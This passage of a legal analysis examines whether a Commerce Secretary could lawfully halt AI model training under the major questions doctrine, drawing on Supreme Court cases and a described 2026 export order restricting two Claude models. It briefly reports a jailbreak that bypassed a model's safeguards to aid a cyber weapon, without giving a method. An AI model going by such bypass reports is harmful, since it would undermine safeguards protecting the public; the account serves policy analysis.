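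The Maritime Executive's *Judge Grants Florida's Motion for Injunction Against CDC Cruise Rules* reports that in June 2021 the judge found Florida "highly likely to prevail" on its claim that the CDC had exceeded its delegated power or that the delegation was unconstitutional. The judge barred the CDC from enforcing the order against ships using Florida's ports but delayed the injunction until July 18, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2021). The court also found the order arbitrary. The Network for Public Health Law's *State of Florida v. Becerra, et al* lists what the CDC had failed to consider, including vaccination rates, foreign cruise lines' success in reopening, and less restrictive measures.

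The ruling has limited value as precedent because it was a trial judge's preliminary decision, which binds no other court, and it concerned the terms for reopening. The no-sail orders had lasted more than seven months and ended before the judge ruled. A 30-day halt could also expire before a court ruled on it.

The ruling is still a warning for the government, because the CDC lost even though regulating crowded ships, which can carry infection from port to port, dealt with disease far more directly than banning evictions had. So the Secretary's point that a halt acts directly on the danger helps but may not be enough. The company could also use the finding on less restrictive measures to argue for closer monitoring instead of a halt.

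### A large mandate that survived

On the day the Supreme Court blocked the workplace vaccine rule, its decision in *Biden v. Missouri* allowed another vaccine mandate to take effect. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had required staff to be vaccinated at facilities that receive money from Medicare and Medicaid, the main federal health insurance programs. The Well News' *Supreme Court Blocks Vaccine Mandate for Large Businesses* reports that President Biden said the rule would cover 10.4 million workers at 76,000 facilities.

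The vaccine mandate for health workers was large, controversial and new, and it rested on broad statutory language. According to Justia's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the statute lets the Secretary make regulations "necessary to the efficient administration" of the Secretary's functions, which include ensuring that providers protect patients' health and safety. The majority relied on how well the mandate fitted this work. The Secretary routinely sets conditions on health workers' qualifications and duties, and requiring vaccination protects patients from infection by the people treating them. Health workers and public health organizations overwhelmingly supported the rule. The majority called the mandate a "straightforward and predictable example" of the regulations Congress had authorized, in a passage quoted in George Washington University's *Biden v. Missouri; Becerra v. Louisiana*.

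The vote was 5–4, with Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett dissenting, according to SCOTUSblog's *Biden v. Missouri*. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both vaccine cases, so just two justices distinguished between the two rules. But the result survived a renewed challenge by ten states, which the Court refused in October 2022, as Bloomberg Law's *Biden Health-Care Vaccine Mandate Survives Supreme Court Appeal* (2022) reports.

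The Secretary's established role in protecting patients probably explains why the health mandate survived better than the fact that it was a condition of federal funding, which a hospital can in principle refuse. The funding explanation has become less convincing since *Biden v. Nebraska*, where the government argued that the major questions doctrine applies only when an agency regulates people, not when it provides benefits. The Supreme Court replied that it had never drawn such a line.

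A halt order would be easier to defend if it built on a similar role the agency already had. If an agency already set security standards for AI computing facilities, inspected them each year and required repairs when they failed, a temporary stop at a facility that ignored those requirements would look like ordinary enforcement. The Secretary in the example has no such history.

### The price of a 30-day stop

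Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The quarter has 92 days, so the company took in about

$17 billion ÷ 92 = $185 million a day.

Stopping the whole company for 30 days would therefore interrupt about $5.5 billion of revenue. The sums in the Supreme Court's cases give a rough sense of how large that is.

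| Action | Sum in the opinions | Compared with a 30-day stop of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Student loan cancellation | $430 billion of debt | 78 times as large |
| Eviction ban | Nearly $50 billion of rental assistance | 9 times as large |
| Clean Power Plan | $5 billion to $8 billion of costs by 2030, as EPA estimated | About the same |

The Clean Power Plan makes it hard to argue that $5.5 billion is too little to raise a major question. The *West Virginia* majority also cited a much larger estimate, that the plan would reduce economic output by at least a trillion dollars by 2040. Justice Kagan replied that this was a change of a few tenths of 1 percent, and that EPA expected benefits of $32 billion to $54 billion by 2030. Each side in a dispute over AI could likewise choose the figures that favor it. Justice Gorsuch listed a requirement of "billions of dollars in spending" by private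 parties as one sign of a major question. If lost revenue counts, stopping Anthropic would reach $2 billion in 11 days.

Lost revenue is a rough measure of harm. Some customers would move to competitors, so part of the $5.5 billion would go to those competitors and not be lost to the economy. Other customers might have built their products on Claude and suffer losses that do not appear in Anthropic's accounts. But the Supreme Court accepted a proxy in the eviction case, and a judge would probably accept one here.

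The example order is far cheaper, because it stops only training and the company can keep selling its service. Most of the immediate cost is idle equipment. Assume that each of the 100,000 accelerators could be rented out for $3 an hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the idle chips would cost

100,000 × 720 × $3 = $216 million.

That is less than half of 1 percent of the eviction figure. Delaying the next model could cost the company more, but nobody could reliably estimate that cost in advance. Judged by this order alone, the economic sign of a major question is weak.

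### Whether the order or the power counts

The company would ask the judge to consider the full power that the Secretary claims, not only the order. It would have strong support in *West Virginia*. The Clean Power Plan did not close the coal industry, but the majority observed that on EPA's reading the agency could go further and perhaps force coal plants "to cease making power altogether". The majority added in a footnote that a power to guide states in setting performance standards for existing plants is not a power to make those plants "effectively cease to exist". The footnote, which is the closest the Court came in that case to discussing a halt, suggests that authority over how a facility operates does not include authority to shut it down.

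Earlier cases followed the same approach. In 2014, the Supreme Court rejected an EPA reading of "air pollutant" partly because it would have required permits for millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings. The questions about groceries and computers in the eviction case also concerned orders the CDC had never issued.

Justice Kagan argued that the majority in *West Virginia* had exaggerated both the plan's significance and the breadth of EPA's power. The plan never took effect, but the power industry still exceeded its national target, largely by the same shift to cleaner sources. She added that the statute required EPA to consider costs and energy needs, which would have ruled out closing every coal plant. Without those limits, she noted, even conventional controls could be ruinous, since a requirement to capture carbon could force coal plants to close. But the majority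 thought that a duty to weigh such factors showed how much national policy EPA would be deciding.

Most of these actions were enormous, so the Court rarely had to decide how to treat a modest order that rests on a vast power. Courts are likely to give more weight to the power claimed than to the size of the order, because the Secretary could rely on a ruling that "measures" includes a stop at one site to defend a stop at any other. Still, a judge could reasonably treat the order's modesty as a reason to uphold it and leave harder cases for later.

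The invented statute does badly on this test. The same reading would let the Secretary stop training at all 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers, which together have about 105 times the power of the example site. If they had as many chips per unit of power as the example site, and those chips were as valuable, 30 days of idleness would cost about $23 billion. Nothing in the text limits a stop to 30 days or to training. The Secretary could close Anthropic completely, and at $185 million a day, that order alone would pass the $50 billion figure from the eviction case after about nine months.

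The Secretary's best response is that the statute requires a *serious* national security risk, so an order against every facility would need evidence of such a risk at every facility. That is a firmer limit than the CDC could offer. A promise to use the power sparingly would be a much weaker response, because the next Secretary could abandon it.

### A new statute with vague words

All four of the best-known cases since 2021 involved statutes written before the problem at hand arose. The public health provision was 77 years old at the time of the eviction ruling, and the student aid law was about 20. A statute on advanced computing would not have this weakness. A company ordered to halt could not argue that Congress had a different problem in mind. If the agency used the statute soon after enactment, the company also could not accuse it of discovering a hidden power after decades of inaction.

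*King v. Burwell* (2015) shows that even a recent statute can raise a major question. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, offered tax credits to people who bought coverage on certain exchanges. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided that the credits were also available on exchanges set up by the federal government. Billions of dollars a year and the price of insurance for millions of people depended on the answer, as the Court later recalled in *Biden v. Nebraska*. The IRS also had no expertise in health insurance policy. The Court held that Congress would not have left the question to the IRS without saying so expressly.

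The government won *King*. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the IRS, but it interpreted the law itself and agreed that the tax credits were available. At the time, losing deference put an agency at a disadvantage. Since *Loper Bright*, no agency receives that deference, so under *King* alone the Secretary would have to persuade the court, as any agency now must. *King* does not establish that the government loses whenever a recent statute is unclear. *West Virginia*, decided seven years later, requires more of the government.

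The vague wording is still a problem at the second step, because "measures", like "system" in *West Virginia*, can describe almost anything. The majority there wrote that Congress rarely grants extraordinary regulatory power through "modest words" or "vague terms". Justice Kagan answered in dissent that "system" was broad, not vague, and that Congress chooses broad words so that an agency can deal with problems nobody has foreseen.

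A new statute's legislative history could also hurt the Secretary. If an early draft had allowed the government to suspend training and Congress removed that clause before the final vote, the company would argue that the Secretary was taking a power Congress had refused to grant. Justice Kagan objects to the equivalent evidence for old statutes because it comes from later Congresses. Her objection would not apply here, since the evidence would come from the same Congress that wrote the law.

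A new statute therefore removes one sign of a major question but leaves most of the others. How much that helps depends on what kind of rule the major questions doctrine is.

### The dispute over the doctrine's basis

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Alito in *West Virginia*, sees the doctrine as a way to protect the Constitution. Article I gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and he believes agencies would in effect be making laws if courts let them settle major questions under doubtful language. He thinks the doctrine works like the rules that already require a clear statement before courts read a statute to apply retroactively or to remove a state's immunity from lawsuits. *Special Analysis*, by the law firm Hunton, traces the idea to his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), where he described the doctrine as serving the rule that Congress may not transfer its legislative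 power.

Justice Barrett explained in *Biden v. Nebraska* that a court applying a clear-statement rule may reject the best reading of a statute. Unless Congress has ruled out every plausible alternative, the court adopts a weaker reading that avoids the disfavored result. She considers this hard to reconcile with fidelity to the text, and wrote that she would not accept the major questions doctrine if it were a new rule of this type.

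Justice Barrett sees the major questions doctrine as a matter of reading words in context. In her example, a parent gives a babysitter a credit card and says to "make sure the kids have fun", and the babysitter takes the children on an overnight trip to an amusement park. The trip fits the literal words, but few people would think the parent had agreed to it. The answer might change if the parent had left park tickets on the counter or mentioned a budget of $2,000. Justice Barrett argues that courts should read delegations in the same way, expecting Congress to make the most important decisions itself but accepting evidence that it did otherwise. If the agency's reading is the best one in context, the court must adopt it, even on a major question.

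Shugerman (2023), in the article *Biden v. Nebraska*, considers Justice Gorsuch's account a more accurate description of what the Court has done than Justice Barrett's, which he calls "pseudo-textualism". This view has some support in *West Virginia*, where the majority distinguished its approach from routine interpretation and demanded more than a plausible basis in the text. But the majority never called the doctrine a clear-statement rule, and Justice Barrett can reply that in every case the agency's reading was not the best one anyway.

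Justice Kagan denies that a special doctrine is needed. She wrote in *West Virginia* that the Court was textualist only when it suited the majority, and that otherwise rules like this one "magically appear as get-out-of-text-free cards". In her view, the Court decided the earlier cases by ordinary interpretation with some common sense, and agencies lost when they acted far outside their field and when their reading would have disrupted the rest of the statute. Her main example is the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco, which the Court rejected in 2000. The agency had to ensure that the products it regulated were safe. Cigarettes could not be made safe, so it would have had to ban a product for which Congress had written separate laws.

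Justices Gorsuch and Kagan also disagree about the doctrine's history. Justice Gorsuch traces it to 1897, when the Interstate Commerce Commission claimed the power to set railroad rates. The Supreme Court called this "a power of supreme delicacy and importance" and refused to infer it from doubtful language. Justice Kagan pointed out that the Court had never used the term "major questions doctrine" before 2022. She also cited research on the first Congress, which gave the executive branch wide discretion over trade with Native Americans and repayment of the national debt, with hardly any objection. The 1897 passage closely resembles the modern rule, but it is weaker evidence of a continuous tradition, since the next case in Justice Gorsuch's historical account dates from 1980. Justice Kagan's examples show that early Congresses delegated important matters, but not how courts would have read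 an unclear delegation.

These differences could decide whether the example order survives. Under Justice Gorsuch's approach, the Secretary probably loses once the court calls the question major, because "such measures" is the kind of general language he considers insufficient. Under Justice Barrett's, the Secretary has a fair chance. A 30-day stop of one training run, in response to a serious risk that the statute was written to address, is closer to an afternoon at the movies than to a weekend at an amusement park, which would be the equivalent of a national ban on training. Justice Kagan would look at how well the power fits the agency and the statute, and the Secretary's case on that point is reasonably good. The justices were still divided over the doctrine in the tariff case of February 2026, so the government cannot assume that a court will apply the version that favors it.

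## Relying on an emergency or national security

A Secretary of Commerce who stopped a training run would probably call the danger an emergency, a threat to national security, or both. Calling it an emergency does not relax the major questions doctrine. A national security claim might, mainly when the threat comes from abroad, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point. In the leading case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government unsuccessfully defended tariffs by relying on both an emergency and foreign affairs.

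### Two words in an emergency law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Once the President has declared a national emergency, IEEPA authorizes actions listed as nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit". These powers apply to many kinds of dealings, including "importation", in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest.

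In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs in response under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which no earlier President had used for tariffs. Most Canadian and Mexican imports faced a duty of 25 percent, and goods from all trading partners faced at least 10 percent. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The government argued that a tariff is one way to regulate imports. Its case depended on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute.

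On February 20, 2026, the Court rejected that reading by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, but only parts of it had six votes.

| Part of the opinion | What it decides | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| I and II-A-1 | The Constitution gives the power to tax, including by tariffs, to Congress | Six |
| II-A-2 | The major questions doctrine applies, despite the emergency and the effect on foreign affairs | Three: Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett |
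| II-B | The words of IEEPA do not cover tariffs | Six |
| III | The President needed clear authorization and did not have it | Three: Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett |

Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson cast the other three votes for the result. The passages most relevant to a halt order therefore have the support of only a plurality, so they do not bind lower courts as a majority opinion would.

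The six justices agreed that none of the nine verbs in IEEPA refers to tariffs or duties. Many federal statutes let an agency "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which the word includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate securities trading but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

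One comparison in the six-vote part helps the Secretary. In 1976 the Court upheld fees on imported oil under a law that lets the President "take such action" as he "deems necessary" to adjust imports that threaten national security. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished IEEPA from that law partly because IEEPA lacks "such sweeping, discretion-conferring language". The invented statute's phrase, "such measures as the Secretary deems necessary", is nearly the same as the oil law's. But the oil law specifies the task, which is to adjust imports, and a neighboring provision mentions duties, while the invented statute doesn't mention halts.

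### Justice Kagan's ordinary reading

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the major questions doctrine unnecessary because the government lost under the normal rules of interpretation. IEEPA combines its nine verbs with 11 kinds of transaction, which gives

9 × 11 = 99 possible actions.

The other 98 powers let a President restrict or control foreign dealings, and none of them raises revenue. "Regulate importation" fits among them if it means quotas or quarantines, but it would be the "odd man out" if it meant tariffs.

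She also compared IEEPA with the laws in which Congress grants tariff powers. Those laws cap the rate, limit the duration or require an investigation first. One allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days. A President who could impose any tariff under IEEPA could escape all these limits by identifying a foreign threat. Justice Jackson added that the committee reports on IEEPA describe a power to control or freeze foreign property and don't mention taxes.

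Justice Gorsuch accused the three justices who reject the major questions doctrine of inconsistency, since they had read equally broad words generously in the eviction, vaccine, power-plant and student loan cases. Justice Kagan replied that ordinary interpretation will not always favor officials, because Congress delegates in different ways. The three are the most likely to read "measures" broadly, but given Kagan's reply, they might refuse if another statute already set careful limits on stopping AI training and the Secretary used the general phrase to avoid those limits.

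### Why an emergency does not help

The government asked for an exemption for emergency statutes, whose purpose is to let the President respond to dangers nobody foresaw. The plurality refused, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the 1952 case on President Truman's seizure of steel mills that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, declared more than four decades ago during the Iranian hostage crisis. The government also argued that courts cannot review such a declaration. If so, only Congress could end an emergency, and it would need enough votes to override a veto.

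Only three justices joined this passage, but a majority of six had already rejected nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, where the student aid law was also meant for emergencies. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh were in that majority. In their tariff case dissent, they treat the emergency as a reason to read IEEPA broadly, but the exception they propose to the doctrine is for foreign affairs. Lower courts have to follow *Nebraska*, so an official should assume that the doctrine still applies in a declared emergency.

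Justice Gorsuch found a similar rule in the old law of private agents. In 1841 an English court held that a mine's manager could not borrow on the owner's credit without express authority, even to meet a sudden emergency. He compared Congress to the owner and executive officials to the manager.

An emergency can still help the Secretary with procedure. The APA allows some shortcuts when there is good cause or a danger to public safety, and a judge may be more willing to accept incomplete evidence when a delay could be disastrous. But these concessions affect only how the Secretary uses the powers Congress granted, and do not add the power to order a shutdown.

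### Justice Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs

The plurality's answer on foreign affairs was narrower than its answer on emergencies. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a foreign-affairs exception to the major questions doctrine made "little sense when it comes to tariffs", because the government had conceded that the President has no constitutional power of his own to impose them in peacetime. He accepted that Congress may intend to give the President flexibility in many matters of foreign affairs or national security, and he did not say how the doctrine applies to powers other than tariffs.

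Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs at all. He had already written in a concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case on how much power Congress may delegate, that the doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends in "national security or foreign policy contexts". He reasoned that Congress usually wants the President to have substantial authority and flexibility to protect the country, so a broad phrase in a statute in these areas probably means what it appears to mean.

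His tariff dissent gives a second reason. The doctrine exists partly to protect the rule against handing legislative power to the executive, and courts have long applied that rule more loosely to foreign affairs. He would therefore read these statutes as written, without what he calls "a thumb on the scale against the President".

Justice Kavanaugh relied on two earlier cases:

- In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The Court held that this covered detaining an American citizen who had fought with the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention.
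- In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), President Reagan had suspended Americans' claims against Iran as part of the settlement that freed the hostages. The Court upheld this while admitting that no statute specifically authorized it.

Justice Gorsuch answered that in both cases the President had some constitutional power of his own, to command the armed forces or to make agreements with other countries. He agreed that the major questions doctrine may apply with less force where the powers of Congress and the President overlap, but he would apply it in full where the President has only the power Congress delegated.

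Justice Gorsuch also objected that an exception based on an action's purpose would have no clear limit. He asked whether the power-plant and vaccine cases would then count as foreign affairs, since climate change and COVID-19 were global dangers. The same question arises for AI, because almost any danger serious enough to justify a halt could cross a border. Justice Kavanaugh considered Justice Gorsuch's line unworkable, since judges have never agreed on which presidential powers are "inherent" or "independent". Both criticisms are strong, and an AI case could expose either weakness.

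Justice Barrett joined the plurality but disagreed again with Justice Gorsuch about what the doctrine is. She wrote that the Court has "not (yet, anyway)" adopted it as a rule requiring judges to reject a statute's most natural reading. She accepts less obvious clues that Congress meant to delegate a major power, but she found none in IEEPA. A statute written specifically for national security risks from computing might contain such a clue. Justice Gorsuch would give weight to the subject mainly if it involved a power the President already had.

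### Scholars on an exception

Both sides cited Bradley and Goldsmith's *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2024). Bradley and Goldsmith oppose a general foreign affairs exception to the limits on delegation, but would apply those limits less strictly when a statute relates to an independent power of the President. Justice Gorsuch adopted that distinction. Justice Kavanaugh quoted their separate point that Congress has good reason to authorize foreign policy in broad terms. Their position supports his approach to reading a statute's words more than it supports a complete exemption.

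*The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, a 2023 article in the *Michigan Law Review*, finds serious problems both with applying the doctrine to foreign affairs and with exempting them. The United States increasingly fights its adversaries with sanctions and trade restrictions, which rest on very broad statutes. If the doctrine applies, judges will second-guess foreign policy decisions that they are poorly equipped to make. If foreign affairs are exempt, Presidents will be tempted to use foreign affairs statutes for domestic policy, and judges will have to police a boundary between foreign and domestic affairs that hardly exists.

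The article's examples show that the boundary is blurred. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to increase American production of solar cells and heat pumps. The reasons included the conflict with Russia, competition with China and climate change. An order to stop training a model in Texas might have similarly mixed reasons, such as fears that foreign spies will steal the model and that it will help criminals at home.

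In *Foreign Affairs Exceptionalism in Statutory Interpretation*, Ezra (2025) thought it misguided to fear that the doctrine would dangerously constrain the President abroad, and described a "reverse" major questions doctrine for foreign affairs. The tariff ruling a year later makes that optimism harder to share, although the government lost under ordinary interpretation too. *Major Questions About International Agreements* argues more narrowly that the doctrine should not apply to delegations involving international agreements, because Congress cannot simply dictate the result when the executive has to negotiate with another country. This argument would support a halt order that carried out an agreement with another government to pause training, but not the example order, which the Secretary issues alone.

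A February 2026 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch did not fully answer some important points from Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr argues in an October 2026 essay that the opinions were the Court's first attempt to address the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026). She concludes that they leave unclear how, or even whether, the doctrine will apply there in future, which is the fairest reading of the opinions.

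### A power to tax and a power to prohibit

A company facing a halt might argue that if "regulate" is too vague to include a tariff, "measures" is too vague to include a shutdown. But much of the tariff ruling concerns taxation, which weakens the comparison. The plurality thought its concerns applied "with particular force" to Congress's power of the purse, and the part of the opinion that six justices joined treats taxes as different in kind from the other actions IEEPA allows.

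Those other actions include prohibitions. IEEPA contains the word "prohibit", and Presidents had used the statute to block diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and to forbid dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Justice Kavanaugh found it absurd that a President could ban all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. The majority replied that the power to impose tariffs differs in kind from the power to ban imports, even if a tariff is milder. A halt order raises no revenue, so the ruling on the meaning of "regulate" gives little reason to doubt the power to issue one. Whether IEEPA covers computing is a separate question that depends partly on whether the property involves a foreign interest.

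The plurality's method is easier to apply outside tariffs. The plurality looked at how Congress usually grants tariff powers, found explicit words and strict limits, and doubted that Congress had abandoned both in IEEPA. A court could similarly ask how Congress usually lets agencies stop a business. The invented statute lacks safeguards such as the APA's notice rule for license suspensions. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out that the plurality's reasoning, taken at face value, would also rule out import quotas, which are not taxes. The earlier cases on evictions and vaccines show that a power can be extraordinary without raising money.

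In one of Justice Gorsuch's historical examples, the town of Cahaba, Alabama, charged $1,000 for a liquor license, and in 1857 a court treated the fee as a ban. The town's charter specifically mentioned liquor licenses and allowed whatever rules "shall appear to them requisite and necessary" for its security and welfare, but the court held that a power to prohibit sales required an express grant. The charter's wording is uncomfortably close to "deems necessary".

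Under Justice Thomas's view, a domestic prohibition is harder to defend than a tariff. He wrote separately that Congress may not delegate the power to make rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property, however clearly it tries, and he includes the regulation of interstate commerce in that power. He regards importing as a privilege, so Congress may let the President control it. He cited a 1794 law that let the President stop all ships, including American ones, from leaving American ports whenever "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require".

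### Counting votes on two halt orders

In the original example, the Secretary orders an American company to stop training a model for 30 days. Assume the Secretary fears that the model will help criminals inside the United States. For comparison, suppose that a foreign government is using the company's existing models to plan attacks on American power grids. Under the same invented statute, the Secretary orders the company to stop serving users in that country for 30 days.

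The table gives estimates of how the nine justices who decided the tariff case would vote on whether each order is lawful. The estimates are based on their opinions in that case and in the earlier major questions cases.

| Justices | Training halt for a domestic danger | Ban on access from the foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Lean toward upholding | Lean toward upholding |
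| Kavanaugh | Open | Probably uphold |
| Alito | Leans against | Probably uphold |
| Thomas | Probably against | Probably uphold |
| Barrett | Open | Open |
| Roberts | Leans against | Open |
| Gorsuch | Probably against | Leans against |

By this count, the training halt starts with three votes for it, four against and two open, so the Secretary needs both Justice Barrett and Justice Kavanaugh. Six justices accept the major questions doctrine for domestic matters, including the three who dissented in the tariff case. The ban on foreign access starts with six votes, so the Secretary could lose one and still have the five needed.

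Justice Kavanaugh made a similar count in a footnote to his dissent. At most three justices wanted to apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, three did not recognize it at all, and three would exempt foreign affairs, so six would not apply it there. The count correctly describes how the justices reason, but it doesn't predict who wins. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson are among the six, and they ruled against the President in the tariff case by ordinary interpretation. If they decided that "measures" did not include cutting off foreign customers, the ban would have only three likely votes.

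The domestic count depends heavily on what Justice Kavanaugh means by "national security". In his 2025 concurrence, he names it alongside foreign policy, as though either were enough, and the invented statute expressly concerns national security. In his tariff dissent, however, he mostly discusses foreign affairs and stresses that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America. He also voted to block the workplace vaccine rule, although the pandemic was global. A purely domestic danger probably falls outside his exception. He might still uphold the halt because the statute is new and concerns advanced computing, or because he thinks Congress need not use any particular words to grant a major power.

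Justice Gorsuch's vote on foreign access is uncertain for a different reason. Preventing an attack from abroad involves the President's role as commander in chief, and Gorsuch might think that weakens the doctrine. But selling a service to foreign customers is foreign commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. The invented statute also empowers the Secretary of Commerce, while most of the arguments for flexibility concern the President. An order the President personally directed would be somewhat easier to defend on this ground.

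Court rulings on orders that combine foreign and domestic elements are even harder to predict. If the Secretary halted a model's training in Texas because foreign spies were about to steal it, the threat would be foreign but the order would restrict an American company's work at home. Justice Kavanaugh accepts that foreign policy often has significant domestic effects. Justice Thomas might nevertheless see the order as restricting a company's use of its own property, and conclude that Congress could not leave such a restriction to the Secretary's discretion.

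A trial judge would have to rule on a halt order long before the Supreme Court resolved these questions. When no opinion has a majority, lower courts generally look for the narrowest ground that supports the result. Justice Kavanaugh doubts that the plurality's view on foreign affairs controls later cases, and the Federalist Society's *Major Questions Doctrine from West Virginia v. EPA to Learning Resources* lists as an open question how much weight the plurality's analysis carries in lower courts. One judge could demand clear authorization for a halt order while another read the same statute in the ordinary way, so the Secretary's lawyers should prepare to show clear authorization.

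## The June 2026 order against two Claude models and the route to court

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's Claude models, which nearly brought such questions before a trial judge. The department acted under export law, which Congress has largely exempted from the APA, and withdrew the restriction after 18 days.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

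At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in the letter, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026). Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement would last until the department revised or rescinded it.

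Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

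On June 26, the department sent a second letter exempting a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reports. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

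By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made four commitments as well:

- Government partners get early access to test the most capable new models and their safeguards.
- Anthropic quickly tells the government about significant jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.
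- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

The law firm Steptoe describes commitments of this kind as conditions of Fable 5's return, while Anthropic presents them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The June 26 letter partly supports Steptoe's description, because it mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

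### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest early version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

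In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

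Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the statement, the jailbreak exposed minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. On June 30 Anthropic added that the evidence came from Amazon researchers and included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. It said that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and that the Commerce Department's own AI testing center considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

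The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic refused to act on it. Anthropic gives more detail on the first point, naming the models it used for comparison, but it had an obvious interest in the answer. Neither of its statements mentions an earlier request to withdraw Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a reason to take the government's concern seriously. Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on safeguards that users could not easily bypass.

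### What the order stopped

The order restricted access to two models and closed no facility. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the letter did not prevent the company from training new ones. In practice the order was a suspension of service, the third kind of halt in the first section's table.

Export law gives the government little direct power to stop training at an American site. If an American company trains a model in Texas with American staff, nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything. An export order could still slow the work by denying foreign researchers access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Rozenshtein warns that such a ban might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

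The government has more power over data centers abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier of advanced chips now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about

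12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 760 chips.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That could force a facility to stop its work for those customers only.

The June order is still useful for judging a facility halt because it shows how fast an agency can act by letter, how an order about some users can stop service to all users, and how hard it is to challenge an order under a statute that excludes the APA.

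### The authority that the letter cited

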